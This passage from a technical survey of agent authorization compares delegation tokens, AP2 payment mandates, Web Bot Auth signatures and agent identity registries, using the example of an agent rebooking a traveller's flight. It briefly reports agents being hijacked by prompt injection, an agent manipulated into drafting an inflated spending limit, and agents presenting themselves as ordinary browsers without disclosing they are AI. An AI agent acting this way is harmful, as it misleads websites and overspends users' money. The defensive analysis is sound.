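Repeating a scripted check 100 times shows that the software is consistent, so these 600 runs are closer to six tests. Only the new protocol stopped two of the attacks, which broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have. Neither rule is hard to get around. One requires a purpose, but any text will do. The other limits handovers, but Bucci and colleagues warn that a company forbidden to pass on a permission can make the requests itself on someone else's behalf. The booking company could do this for a subcontractor, and the airline would see a valid chain without the subcontractor in it.

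The attacks didn't include someone replaying a stolen token before it expired, an agent misusing a permission it had, a stolen signing key, agents working together, or a service that skips the checks. *AIP* lists most of these as risks the protocol leaves open. Stolen keys may be a particular problem with agents, because nobody knows whether a language model can keep a secret from someone who asks cleverly enough. One remedy Bucci and colleagues mention is to give the keys to a separate, conventional program that makes requests on the agent's behalf.

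The budget is also weaker than it sounds, because the token sets a limit but doesn't track how much has been spent. The booking agent could make two $280 changes with one $300 token, and both would pass unless something else kept a running total.

### Requirements for chains between companies

Most of these designs are easiest to use when the companies know one another. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual's draft for the IETF's WIMSE group, sets out what a solution would need when they don't. The August version lists ten requirements but no mechanism. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company locally check a delegation chain that began at another company while also supporting cancellation and a joint record of what happened.

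Macaroons and their successors already meet, or nearly meet, several of the requirements. The airline should be able to verify from the token alone that no handover widened the permission, and decide without calling the company where the chain began. That call would take time, fail whenever the company's server was down, and let that company see where its customers' agents go. The airline should also be able to check that the sender has the right key and that nobody along the way replaced Ana with another person.

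Reece also wants the airline to check separately whether the agent may change bookings and whether Ana is entitled to this one. Otherwise, someone could trick an agent that is allowed to change bookings into changing a stranger's. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

When an act needs a person's approval at the last moment, the token itself should say so, and no intermediary should be able to remove that condition. The approval should cover one exact act and work once. A refused request shouldn't use it up, because otherwise an attacker could destroy Ana's approvals by submitting slightly wrong requests. The draft reports on two outside projects that have implemented much of this, but Reece notes that neither yet includes the need for approval in the delegated token.

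*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) already uses nine of the requirements on the list to compare two proposed kinds of evidence.

### When somebody withdraws permission

If the airline checks only the token, it won't know that Ana changed her mind ten minutes ago. The usual answer, as with token exchange, is to make tokens expire quickly. *AIP* recommends less than an hour, which is still enough time to rebook a flight, and leaves a full cancellation system for a later version. Biscuit's documentation leaves cancellation to systems outside the token.

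UCAN lets anyone earlier in the chain cancel a later handover by sending a signed message, and a cancellation is permanent. If Ana cancels her permission to the platform, the airline will refuse requests that depend on it, including the gateway's. But the airline will go on accepting the chain if the message doesn't reach it, so the specification treats cancellation as a last line of defence. A lost message is less of a problem for Ana than for someone sharing files across many computers, because only one airline can change her booking and she can contact it directly.

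*AgentCap* (2026) is stricter. Its verifier checks for cancellation at every hop on every request and never reuses an earlier result. Reece seeks a compromise in which the airline keeps a signed list of cancellations and refuses requests when the list is too old. Either way, the airline needs recent information from outside the token.

The Authority Protocol, which the company ChainIT describes in *Provable Authority*, a white paper dated September 1, goes furthest in this direction. Suppose Ana is travelling for work and her employer lets the booking agent spend $300 on a change. At noon the finance department lowers the limit to $200. A token from that morning still has the $300 limit, and its signature is still valid. ChainIT's system would treat the morning's grant only as evidence of what the employer had allowed. Just before the payment, it checks the employer's current record, reserves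 the money and issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction.

How current the record must be depends on the risk. The system accepts a stored status report only if

current time − time of report ≤ the smaller of the limit for that level of risk and the limit in the organization's policy.

A small, reversible payment to a known company can rely on a stored report. A new payee, a changed destination or an irreversible payment requires a live check. Reserving the money prevents two simultaneous requests from spending the same $300, which the Agent Identity Protocol's budget doesn't do. If a payment times out, the system must check whether it went through before trying again.

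ChainIT is describing its own product. The protocol also brings back the reliance on a central service that travelling tokens were supposed to avoid. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for payments, because a live check adds little time to a task that already takes a language model several seconds, and the employer's current limit matters more than this morning's. Checking everything offline makes more sense for small, frequent acts such as reading a calendar.

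### Restrictions the airline does not understand

Ana might also say "only if I can still get a refund". Her platform could add a line requiring a refundable fare, but the airline's booking system might have no field for that. If the system ignored the line, the restriction would have no effect.

When a service can't check a restriction, the standard response is to refuse the request. A macaroon works this way by default, since the airline must confirm that every restriction holds and can't confirm one it doesn't recognize. Under UCAN, a condition on a field that the request lacks normally counts as false. *AIP* requires services to reject policy rules that are too advanced for them. Reece asks services to refuse a request when they don't recognize a requirement for human approval.

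Refusing is safe, but if unusual restrictions make requests fail, platforms will start leaving them out, and Ana will get her new flight without the protection she asked for. One remedy is a shared vocabulary, and Birgisson and colleagues already thought macaroons would need a common library of restrictions. Another is to keep restrictions simple. *InterSAGE* (2026) has services compare sets of permitted actions, which requires no policy language but suits a list of actions better than a condition about refunds.

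Companies that can all read a restriction may still interpret it differently. A $300 limit might or might not include taxes and the change fee, and "today" might end at midnight where Ana is or where the airline is. Cryptography can preserve the number, but the companies still have to agree on what it includes. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that restrictions have to keep their meaning as they pass from one system to another.

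### Trust in the first issuer

Every link in a chain can be valid even if the first statement is false. This hardly matters if the airline issued the first token after Ana logged in. But if the platform issued it, the airline has to trust another company's account of what Ana wanted, as with token exchange.

According to Reece, a company can get an unknown platform's public key automatically, for example from a public directory, but connecting that key to a real business takes an initial act of trust. Reece concedes that no mechanism removes this step, but argues that the airline has to do it only once for each platform. When the platform later changes its keys, it can sign the new ones with the old ones. The airline can also ask for stronger evidence before more expensive actions.

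That is better than negotiating every interaction, but the airline learns only which company it is dealing with, and that company may still be careless about its users. Zhou and Zhang point out that in some systems a language model chooses the initial permission. If the model turns Ana's $300 limit into $900, every later company will enforce $900. Having Ana sign the terms herself would solve part of this problem, but even a correct limit allows acts she never intended.

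### Companies that will not adopt the format

Macaroons are twelve years old, and most websites still don't use them. Neil Madden (2024) listed reasons in his slides: there was no standard, few people liked the main software library, and companies may prefer "boring" technology. He also showed how macaroons could fit into OAuth by treating ordinary token fields, such as the expiry time, as restrictions. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, now hosts Biscuit, and UCAN's delegation specification is a release candidate.

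The best reply is that the airline can start issuing macaroons as its OAuth access tokens without waiting for other companies. Companies that know the format can add restrictions, and the rest can treat the tokens as ordinary strings of characters. However, MCP forbids servers from passing on the access tokens they receive, so the airline's token would have to travel separately from the credential the booking agent uses to access the gateway.

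Others would keep the existing formats. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, by Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), proposes an extra field containing a verifiable chain. The three work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, so large companies have at least some interest. Sweeney's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) wraps existing credentials so that agents never see them, without changing how authorization servers behave. ChainIT proposes adapters for payment systems that don't accept its credentials.

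Patents can also slow a standard down. In *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (July 2026), Reece disclosed a pending patent application covering the draft's requirements section and offered royalty-free licences.

Partial adoption leaves a bigger gap, because the airline may accept narrow tokens and still accept Ana's password and the tool provider's API key. If the assistant has the password, or the gateway uses the API key, the request can reach the airline without the $300 limit. Reece says explicitly that the requirements assume the agent has no other way to reach the airline. Meeting them shows that the token was valid but doesn't show that Ana's permission governed what happened. To close the gap, the airline would have to refuse passwords and general-purpose keys for requests from agents, which would require it to tell which requests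 come from agents.

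## Having the user sign the transaction

In the designs described so far, a company usually writes Ana's $300 limit into a token, and the airline has to trust that the company wrote the right number. Many payment companies would rather have Ana sign the terms of the purchase herself. The router, the booking company and the gateway could still carry her request, but if they changed the flight or the price, the airline or her bank would notice. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (login keys stored on a person's phone or computer), argues that the tools needed to establish trust in agents already exist.

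Online card payments mostly assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent does the buying, it isn't clear whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the bank should pay for a mistake. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message takes over a language model's behaviour. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. If that is right, the airline should ask for something that no agent can forge, so that it doesn't have to trust a chain of agents.

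Signing could also help companies that have no agreement with each other. If Ana's bank gives her a credential with a key, any platform's agent can bring the airline what she signs with that key, as long as the airline trusts the bank's credential.

### Approving one purchase on the spot

Suppose that Ana is looking at her phone, and that the platform's own agent does the shopping. AP2 calls a signed authorization a mandate, and each purchase has two. The checkout mandate is for the merchant and covers what she is buying. The payment mandate is for the companies that move the money and covers the amount, the payee and the card. In version 0.2, which Google released in April, the purchase works roughly like this:

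1. The agent asks the airline for the change. The airline writes out the checkout (flight EX412, $280) and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts a digest of the airline's signed checkout in each.
3. A *trusted surface* shows Ana the terms. This is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, and it might belong to her bank, her phone's maker or the platform. She approves, perhaps with a fingerprint.
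4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with her key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to a *credential provider*, such as the digital wallet that holds her card. The wallet checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which verifies the signature and compares the digest with its own checkout.
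7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the $280.
8. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt with a digest of the mandate they accepted.

If the gateway raises the price before Ana sees it, the airline's signature no longer matches, and if it raises the price afterwards, the digest no longer matches. Because both mandates contain the same digest, nobody can attach her payment to a different checkout. The wallet learns the amount but not the flight. If Ana later disputes the charge, an investigator can put the two mandates and two receipts together. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves others to decide how long companies keep these records and how disputes are settled.

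However, AP2 also allows the platform to sign with its own key instead of Ana's, after showing her the terms on its own screen. The documentation's sample mandates use a key of this kind. The airline then has the platform's word that Ana approved, much as it would with a token the platform issued, and has to decide separately whether to trust each platform. An on-the-spot purchase may not need any of this, since, according to AP2, an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose when the user approves the final checkout.

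### Approving in advance, within limits

The protocol adds more when Ana puts her phone away. She then signs *open* mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished purchase, and the agent later signs *closed* ones for the flight it picks. Her open payment mandate might look like this, without the parts that hide details from companies that don't need them:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
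  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 30000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "example_air", "name": "Example Air" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(digest of the open checkout mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1796515140
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The `cnf` field ties the mandate to the agent's key, much as DPoP ties a token to its holder's key. When the agent finds a $280 flight, it signs the closed mandates and sends them with Ana's open ones. A $450 charge would fail. A purchase would also fail if it had a limit that the company checking it didn't recognize, although that company can ask for Ana to come back and approve the final purchase herself.

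The $300 limit is in the payment mandate, so the wallet and the payment processor enforce it, and the airline may never see it. The mandate is probably the right place for a spending limit, but the limit protects Ana only if the charge goes through that wallet. If the booking company pays with its own card and bills her later, nobody compares the price with her mandate.

"Friday" is harder to express. AP2's limit on items is a list of product identifiers, so the agent would have to search first and then ask Ana to sign for, say, EX412 or EX418. AP2's limit on dates controls when the payment happens, not when the plane leaves. AP2 permits new limits, so airlines and platforms could define one for departure dates.

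The maximum price can also be misread, because the documentation defines it as a whole number of cents but its short example shows 100.50. A developer who copied the example might write Ana's $300 limit as 300, which other companies would read as $3, though this would only block her purchase. A wallet that expected dollars would read the correct value, 30000, as $30,000.

Suppose everyone gets the format right, EX412 costs $180 and EX418 costs $299, and the agent picks EX418. Every check passes, because the mandates prove that Ana's key was used to approve either flight at up to $300, and that this agent chose one of them. They don't prove that she would have chosen it, or that the agent looked for the cheaper one. Her signature becomes weaker evidence that she wanted a particular purchase as the range she approves gets wider.

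The agent also drafts the range that Ana signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built a test version of AP2 and demonstrated a case where a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80, the agent drafts an $80 maximum, and the user accepts the explanation. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid. They propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. This works only if the surface gets the limit from Ana and not from the agent.

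The platform hands Ana's task to a booking company, but version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and her open mandate names one agent's key. The platform could choose the booking company before she signs and put that company's key in the mandate. Alternatively, the booking agent could only search, and the platform could sign the final purchase with its own agent's key. The second arrangement seems better because neither the booking company nor the gateway would have to sign anything on her behalf.

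Aviv and colleagues point out that when a marketplace sells for other companies, the signed record may name only the marketplace. If the tool provider sold Example Air's flights under its own name, Ana would have signed for a purchase from the tool provider.

### Mandates used twice or in the wrong place

An agent that gets no answer from the airline will often try again. If the first attempt worked, Ana could pay $280 twice. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found that the specification for the first version of AP2 didn't require anyone to keep track of used mandates. A retry, a duplicated task or a copy from a debugging log could therefore succeed until the mandate expired. The specification also didn't strictly require a check at the moment of payment that the mandate was meant for that merchant. Where several merchants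 share a payment processor, a mandate for one might be used to pay another.

They propose a verifier that sits in front of the merchant and makes two extra checks. For the first, the signed mandate includes a digest of its context:

H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA256 is a standard function for computing digests, and ‖ means joining the pieces. The verifier recomputes H from the request that arrived and rejects the request if the two values differ. For the second check, each mandate contains a nonce, a value that works only once. The verifier checks a register for the nonce and records it there in a single step, so two simultaneous copies can't both be accepted.

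In a simulation, the verifier stopped every attack, and a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none. This is unsurprising, since the researchers wrote both systems and the verifier checks directly for repeated numbers. Comparing the verifier's two checks is more useful. The nonce alone stopped repeats of the same purchase but not mandates redirected elsewhere, while the context digest alone stopped redirected mandates but not repeats. Running both checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

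A real deployment would be harder because every verifier that might accept the mandate would have to consult the same register. The register also deletes each nonce after a set time, 60 seconds in the paper's design, and the verifier rejects any mandate older than that. This time limit works for a closed mandate that the agent signs just before paying, but not for an open one that Ana signed in the morning.

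Version 0.2 fixes part of the problem. The digest of the airline's checkout ties a closed mandate to one purchase, and the agent's key ties an open mandate to one agent. But AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to avoid using an open mandate twice. The software mustn't sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. So if the platform's software is faulty or compromised, Ana's protection against being charged $280 twice may depend on which wallet she uses. Lan and colleagues also concede that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

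### What Visa and Mastercard vouch for

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly lets merchants verify the agent. The agent signs its web requests with a key that Visa recognizes, so a merchant can distinguish it from an unknown bot. The agent can also pass on details that help the merchant recognize the customer. The airline could learn from this that the agent belongs to Visa's programme, but it wouldn't get Ana's signature on the $300 limit.

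Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and gives them card tokens to pay with. Mastercard and Google have since developed Verifiable Intent, which works with AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a way for users to authorize and control what agents do for them. Visa's protocol mostly helps identify the calling software and who is behind it, while Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent together are also meant to show what the user authorized.

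Google and Mastercard are now working on common standards through the FIDO Alliance, to which they contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent in April, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which will evaluate and build on both contributions. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents can prove delegated authority more generally.

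EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported on a joint effort to connect the existing schemes. Even so, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that merchants probably shouldn't wait for one protocol to win.

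Companies are releasing products before the standards are finished. Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). But Aviv and colleagues searched for a complete public deployment of AP2 for their August paper and found none, and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. So there is good evidence that the signatures can work as designed, but very little evidence about whether shoppers read what they sign or whether mandates help anyone win a dispute.

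### Requests with nothing definite to sign

Moving one flight is easy because the airline can describe the whole purchase in a short document. But if Ana asks for "a cheap weekend somewhere warm", there are no product identifiers to list. She could sign a budget that works with any merchant, but that would prove little about the trip she ends up with. She could instead approve the flight, the hotel and the airport bus separately, but a trusted surface can't prevent the consent fatigue that would follow.

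Many of the tasks people give agents aren't payments. An agent may send an email, share a file or cancel a booking, with no wallet or card network to check a mandate. Ana's flight change might not involve a payment either, if the airline waived the fee. AP2's documentation says that its model could apply more generally, and the protocol allows new types of mandate, so the airline could ask Ana to sign a mandate for the change.

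However, someone would have to get services to ask for such signatures. Card networks can set rules for merchants because merchants need the networks to get paid. No comparable organization can make every email provider, file service and airline demand a signed mandate before acting.

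## Identifying the agent and the company that runs it

If the airline can't get Ana's signature, it may settle for knowing which company is responsible for the request. Airlines have long dealt with travel agencies this way. An airline rarely checks whether a traveller asked for a change, but it knows which accredited agency made it. If the agency broke the rules, the airline sends it a bill, and an agency that keeps breaking them can lose its right to sell tickets. People who favour identifying agents and their operators want something similar for software. They argue that the airline needs a party it can recognize, contact, refuse or hold liable before it asks what Ana authorized.

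This approach doesn't require anything from Ana, such as a key or a digital wallet, and it covers a free booking change as easily as a purchase.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to AI systems, including to each instance, meaning each particular system in use. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. The airline can't tell from the system's general documentation which instance changed Ana's booking, although an ID could include that documentation. An ID could also help people get redress when something goes wrong.

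Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, made a commercial version of the argument in November. Websites could once block intermediaries and ask customers to switch them off, but that stops working if most visitors arrive through agents. A website then has to decide whether to trust an intermediary without seeing the user. Cloudflare proposed the principle that users, websites and agents should keep their responsibilities to one another when an agent stands between them, as Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare sells tools for managing agent traffic, so it benefits if websites agree.

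### What a signed request contains

Websites mostly recognize bots by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent, a line of text that software sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy the text, and the IP address of a rented cloud server may reveal more about the cloud provider than about its customer. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a replacement in which the agent signs its web requests. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025, and the group adopted a draft on September 1. The draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google.

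If the gateway used it, its request to the airline might look like this:

```http
POST /bookings/QX7P2M/change HTTP/1.1
Host: api.airline.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(digest of the request body):
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://gateway.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
  keyid="(fingerprint of the gateway's key)";tag="web-bot-auth"
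Signature: sig1=:(signature):
```

The `Signature-Input` line lists what the signature covers: the method (POST), the airline's host name (`@authority`), the path, the digest of the body and the gateway's own web address. To check the signature, the airline fetches the gateway's public keys from a fixed path on the gateway's website, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It picks the key with the matching fingerprint and verifies the signature against the request it received. The two companies don't need a prior agreement, and the airline can keep the keys for later requests.

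The example covers more than the draft requires. A gateway could comply by signing only the airline's host name, the gateway's own address, the times and the key's fingerprint. Anyone who captured such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same airline, such as a cancellation, until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which is a long time for a signature that can be reused this way. Covering the body is also optional, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body. But the $280 in Ana's request is probably in the body, so a signature that leaves the body out would not protect the amount.

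The draft also has no way to revoke a key immediately. If someone steals the gateway's key, the gateway can remove the key from its website, but the airline may keep accepting signatures made with it until the airline's saved copy of the directory expires.

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at gateway.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission. The fixed address ties the keys to a domain name, so whoever controls the domain is responsible for them, but the airline still has to find out which business that is. The signature also doesn't identify Ana, and the draft leaves authorization and delegation out of scope.

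The signature doesn't prove that an AI agent sent the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity. The signer may also not be the company that built the agent. Under Cloudflare's "signed agents" programme, introduced in its *The age of agents*, the signature comes from the infrastructure or remote browser that the agent uses. If the booking company rents browsers from another firm, the airline may see the browser firm's address.

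A request can carry several signatures. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can then tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. Ana's gateway can't add a signature like the browser's, because the draft forbids a signer from covering an earlier signature if it has changed what that signature covered. The booking company's request was addressed to the gateway, and the gateway writes a new one with a different host, path and body.

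So the airline learns only that the request came from the gateway, which it already knew from the gateway's API key. The signature is safer than the key, but Web Bot Auth is most useful when an agent visits a website directly and the companies that run them have never dealt with each other. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that Web Bot Auth still needs a format for delegation tokens and a way to limit their scope to handle longer chains.

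### Adoption so far

In February, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

More companies have since started signing requests. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around October 12, according to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta hadn't announced the change and that Segura was still seeing relatively few signed requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some requests from some agents and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

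A few large operators could change this quickly. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests the firm saw in a month. If both companies signed all their agents' requests, a website could recognize most of that traffic with two sets of keys. However, the firm's customers may not be typical of the web, and it can count only the agents it detects.

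*FP-Agent* (2026) describes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth as ineffective against agents that choose not to identify themselves. A missing signature proves very little, since most web requests don't have one. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether the sender is hiding anything.

### Registries and company credentials

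An operator can also abandon a web address after the airline blocks it and sign with a new one. Web Bot Auth doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognize them. In other proposals, somebody checks the agent or its operator before issuing an identifier.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry modelled on the domain name system. A governing body would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents and issue them ordinary OpenID Connect tokens. An agent proves to the registrar that it can use a cryptographic key inside a particular chip or security key, and the registrar verifies the manufacturer's certificate for that device. Each device can back only one identity within a namespace (a section of the registry), so a fraudster needs a separate device for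 every identity created there.

The draft has five tiers:

| Tier | What protects the agent's key | How hard it is to create many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip (TPM) in a computer | Hardest: one chip for each |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | Hard: one device for each |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor, as in Apple's devices | Medium: makers differ in what they can prove |
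| Virtual | A simulated security chip on a virtual machine | Medium, but easy for whoever runs the machines |
| Declared | Software only | Easiest: nobody checks any hardware |

Many agents run on rented cloud servers, so they would probably fall into the bottom two tiers. The hardware check also proves less than remote attestation, which provides evidence of what software is running. An agent whose key is held in a genuine chip can still book the wrong flight. More importantly for the airline, the draft allows for a human operator but doesn't require one. The airline could therefore recognize the same agent it dealt with last week and still have no one to bill.

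Drake works for 1id.com, which the draft gives as an example of an organization that issues such identities. The April version was an individual's proposal and was set to expire on October 16. The system depends on a governing body that someone would have to set up.

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, focuses on permissions. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March. KYA-OS gives agents decentralized identifiers, which their controllers can create without a central registry, and records each delegation in a signed credential that states its scope. According to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), companies can verify these credentials without prior coordination. In early demonstrations, verified agents made purchases, and the system could check which agent was acting,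 who the buyer was and whether the agent had permission.

If a company says it supports KYA-OS, the airline would have to check which of the framework's three levels it means. The first accepts existing login identifiers and tokens, and the second adds full checks of decentralized identifiers, delegation credentials and cancellation. The airline would also have to decide whether to trust whoever issued the credential, as with any other token.

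If the airline mainly wants a business it can bill or sue, it could use a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks already use to identify the parties to a trade. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. Accredited issuers check a company's details against official records, such as a national business register, and the company is supposed to renew its code every year. GLEIF has also introduced a signed digital version, the vLEI. vLEI issuers check the identity and authority of the people who represent the company, and the company can then give credentials to people in particular roles.

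An LEI identifies a registered business, which Web Bot Auth does not do. It doesn't show that the business is honest or that it runs the agent making the request. The booking company could link its LEI to its agent by signing the agent's key with its vLEI credential, which would give the airline a legal name for the key.

| Scheme | Who issues the identifier | What somebody checks first | What the airline still needs to find out |
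|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator or its infrastructure provider publishes its own key | Nothing | Which business controls the web address |
| Agent Identity Registry | A registrar | The device, except in the software-only tier | Whether any company answers for the agent |
| KYA-OS | The agent's controller creates the identifier; other parties can issue credentials about it | It depends on the issuer | Whether to trust the issuer |
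| LEI and vLEI | An issuer within GLEIF's system | The company's official records and, for a vLEI, its representatives | Whether this company runs this agent |

The airline could combine these schemes, using Web Bot Auth to recognize a caller, an LEI to look up the company and KYA-OS to check a permission.

### One program or one running copy

An agent's identifier might refer to a program, such as the booking company's flight agent, or to one running copy of it that exists for the 40 seconds it takes to move Ana's flight. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this at a joint session of the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the session as a discussion of the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, which haven't always distinguished a program from a running copy of it. The groups seem to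 have been clearing up a confusion more than arguing for opposing positions.

Whether an identifier refers to a program or to each running copy of it matters when agents create other agents. Suppose the booking agent starts one subagent to compare fares and another to submit the change, and a malicious web page takes over the first. If both use the program's identifier, the airline can't tell them apart, so it must accept or refuse all of the booking company's agents, including those working properly for thousands of travellers. If each subagent has its own identifier, the airline can refuse only the hijacked one. But the booking company may start a replacement a second later with a new identifier and the same weakness, and the airline can't build up a track record for a subagent that lasts 40 seconds.

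An identifier for the company or program therefore seems better for deciding whom to deal with, and an instance identifier for working out what happened. The airline could receive a stable name for the booking company and a random instance number that only the booking company can look up. An investigator could then trace the hijacked subagent without the airline keeping a file on every instance, which is close to what Chan and colleagues wanted from instance IDs.

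The airline can't tell from either identifier what the subagent may do. The subagent that compares fares doesn't need permission to change bookings, and a token whose permissions can only be narrowed could enforce that limit, whatever the subagent is called. Flanagan writes that some questions people ask about subagents aren't strictly about identity, and that not everyone in a transaction needs all the answers.

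### What linked requests reveal

Flanagan worries more about the privacy of the people behind the agents. Websites and data brokers already track what people do online. If companies could reliably link the activities of a person's agents, they might also learn her goals, her constraints, and which decisions she was willing to delegate.

One of her examples is close to Ana's case. A company that sees someone visit several airline websites learns that she may be planning a trip. Her instruction to an agent might reveal that she has a medical condition, that she can't spend much, and that she is going to a job interview she hasn't told her employer about. No company needs all of that, but one that could combine the requests and their attached permissions might piece it together.

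Some of the designs for proving authority make this worse. The delegation token that South and colleagues proposed can include a summary of the agent's goal, and the Agent Identity Protocol requires a stated purpose for every handover. This information helps an investigator decide whether an agent strayed from its task, but it also reveals to each company that handles the request why Ana wants to travel. Permanent identifiers have a similar problem. Drake wants an agent to keep its reputation permanently and across services. That may be fine for a booking company's agent, which works for thousands of people. But if Ana's personal assistant had a permanent identity tied to a chip in her phone, that identity would in effect identify Ana.

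Web Bot Auth avoids the worst of this when an operator uses one key for many customers. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. With a shared key, however, the airline can't separate one abusive customer from the rest.

Pairwise pseudonyms are one reply. Ana has a different identifier at every service, so two services can't match her by comparing identifiers. OpenID Connect already supports this for ordinary logins. The platform could compute each pseudonym as

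pseudonym = SHA256(service ‖ account number ‖ secret)

The airline would always receive the same value for Ana and could block it if she misbehaved, while a hotel would receive a different value. The secret prevents outsiders from finding her account number by trying every possible one until the result matches. Cloudflare now offers websites a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses that agent. This protects Ana from tracking across websites only if each website receives a different value for her.

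Pseudonyms would give Ana little privacy when she changes her flight. The airline has her name and card details, and if the hotel has them too, the two companies can match her records without a shared identifier. The platform can connect all her pseudonyms because it created them. The gateway, which handles requests to many airlines, sees whatever personal details it has to pass along. So pairwise pseudonyms protect her mainly at services that don't otherwise learn who she is.

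Another reply is to leave out the name, since, as Flanagan notes, a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. The gateway can already forward the airline's macaroon for booking QX7P2M without receiving Ana's surname, provided the airline doesn't ask for the surname separately. The airline still knows whose booking it is, as it would have anyway.

Services that don't have a booking to look up could use anonymous credentials. In a simple version, an issuer signs a token without seeing its serial number. Ana's agent later shows the token to a website, which verifies the signature and checks that nobody has used the number before. Even if the website and the issuer compare records, they can't tell from the token which customer received it. Cloudflare says that websites could use such credentials to limit how many requests a user makes, or to block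 one malicious user, without identifying or tracking anyone. Cloudflare has also announced a related project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Pipeline's *Cloudflare Collaborates With Leading Browsers to Develop a Privacy-First Protocol* describes a plan to develop tokens that help people and bots prove their traffic isn't malicious, and to submit the protocol for standardization.

This would suit searching better than buying. An airline can show fares to an agent without knowing whom it represents, and most of the requests in Southern's report went to product and search pages, not to checkout. Keeping searches anonymous would protect much of what Flanagan worries about, including the trips that Ana looks at but doesn't take. When the agent changes a booking or charges a card, the airline needs to know whom the agent represents, but it doesn't need Ana's reasons. If the agent causes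 a problem, the airline can go to the operator.

### Who decides which agents get in

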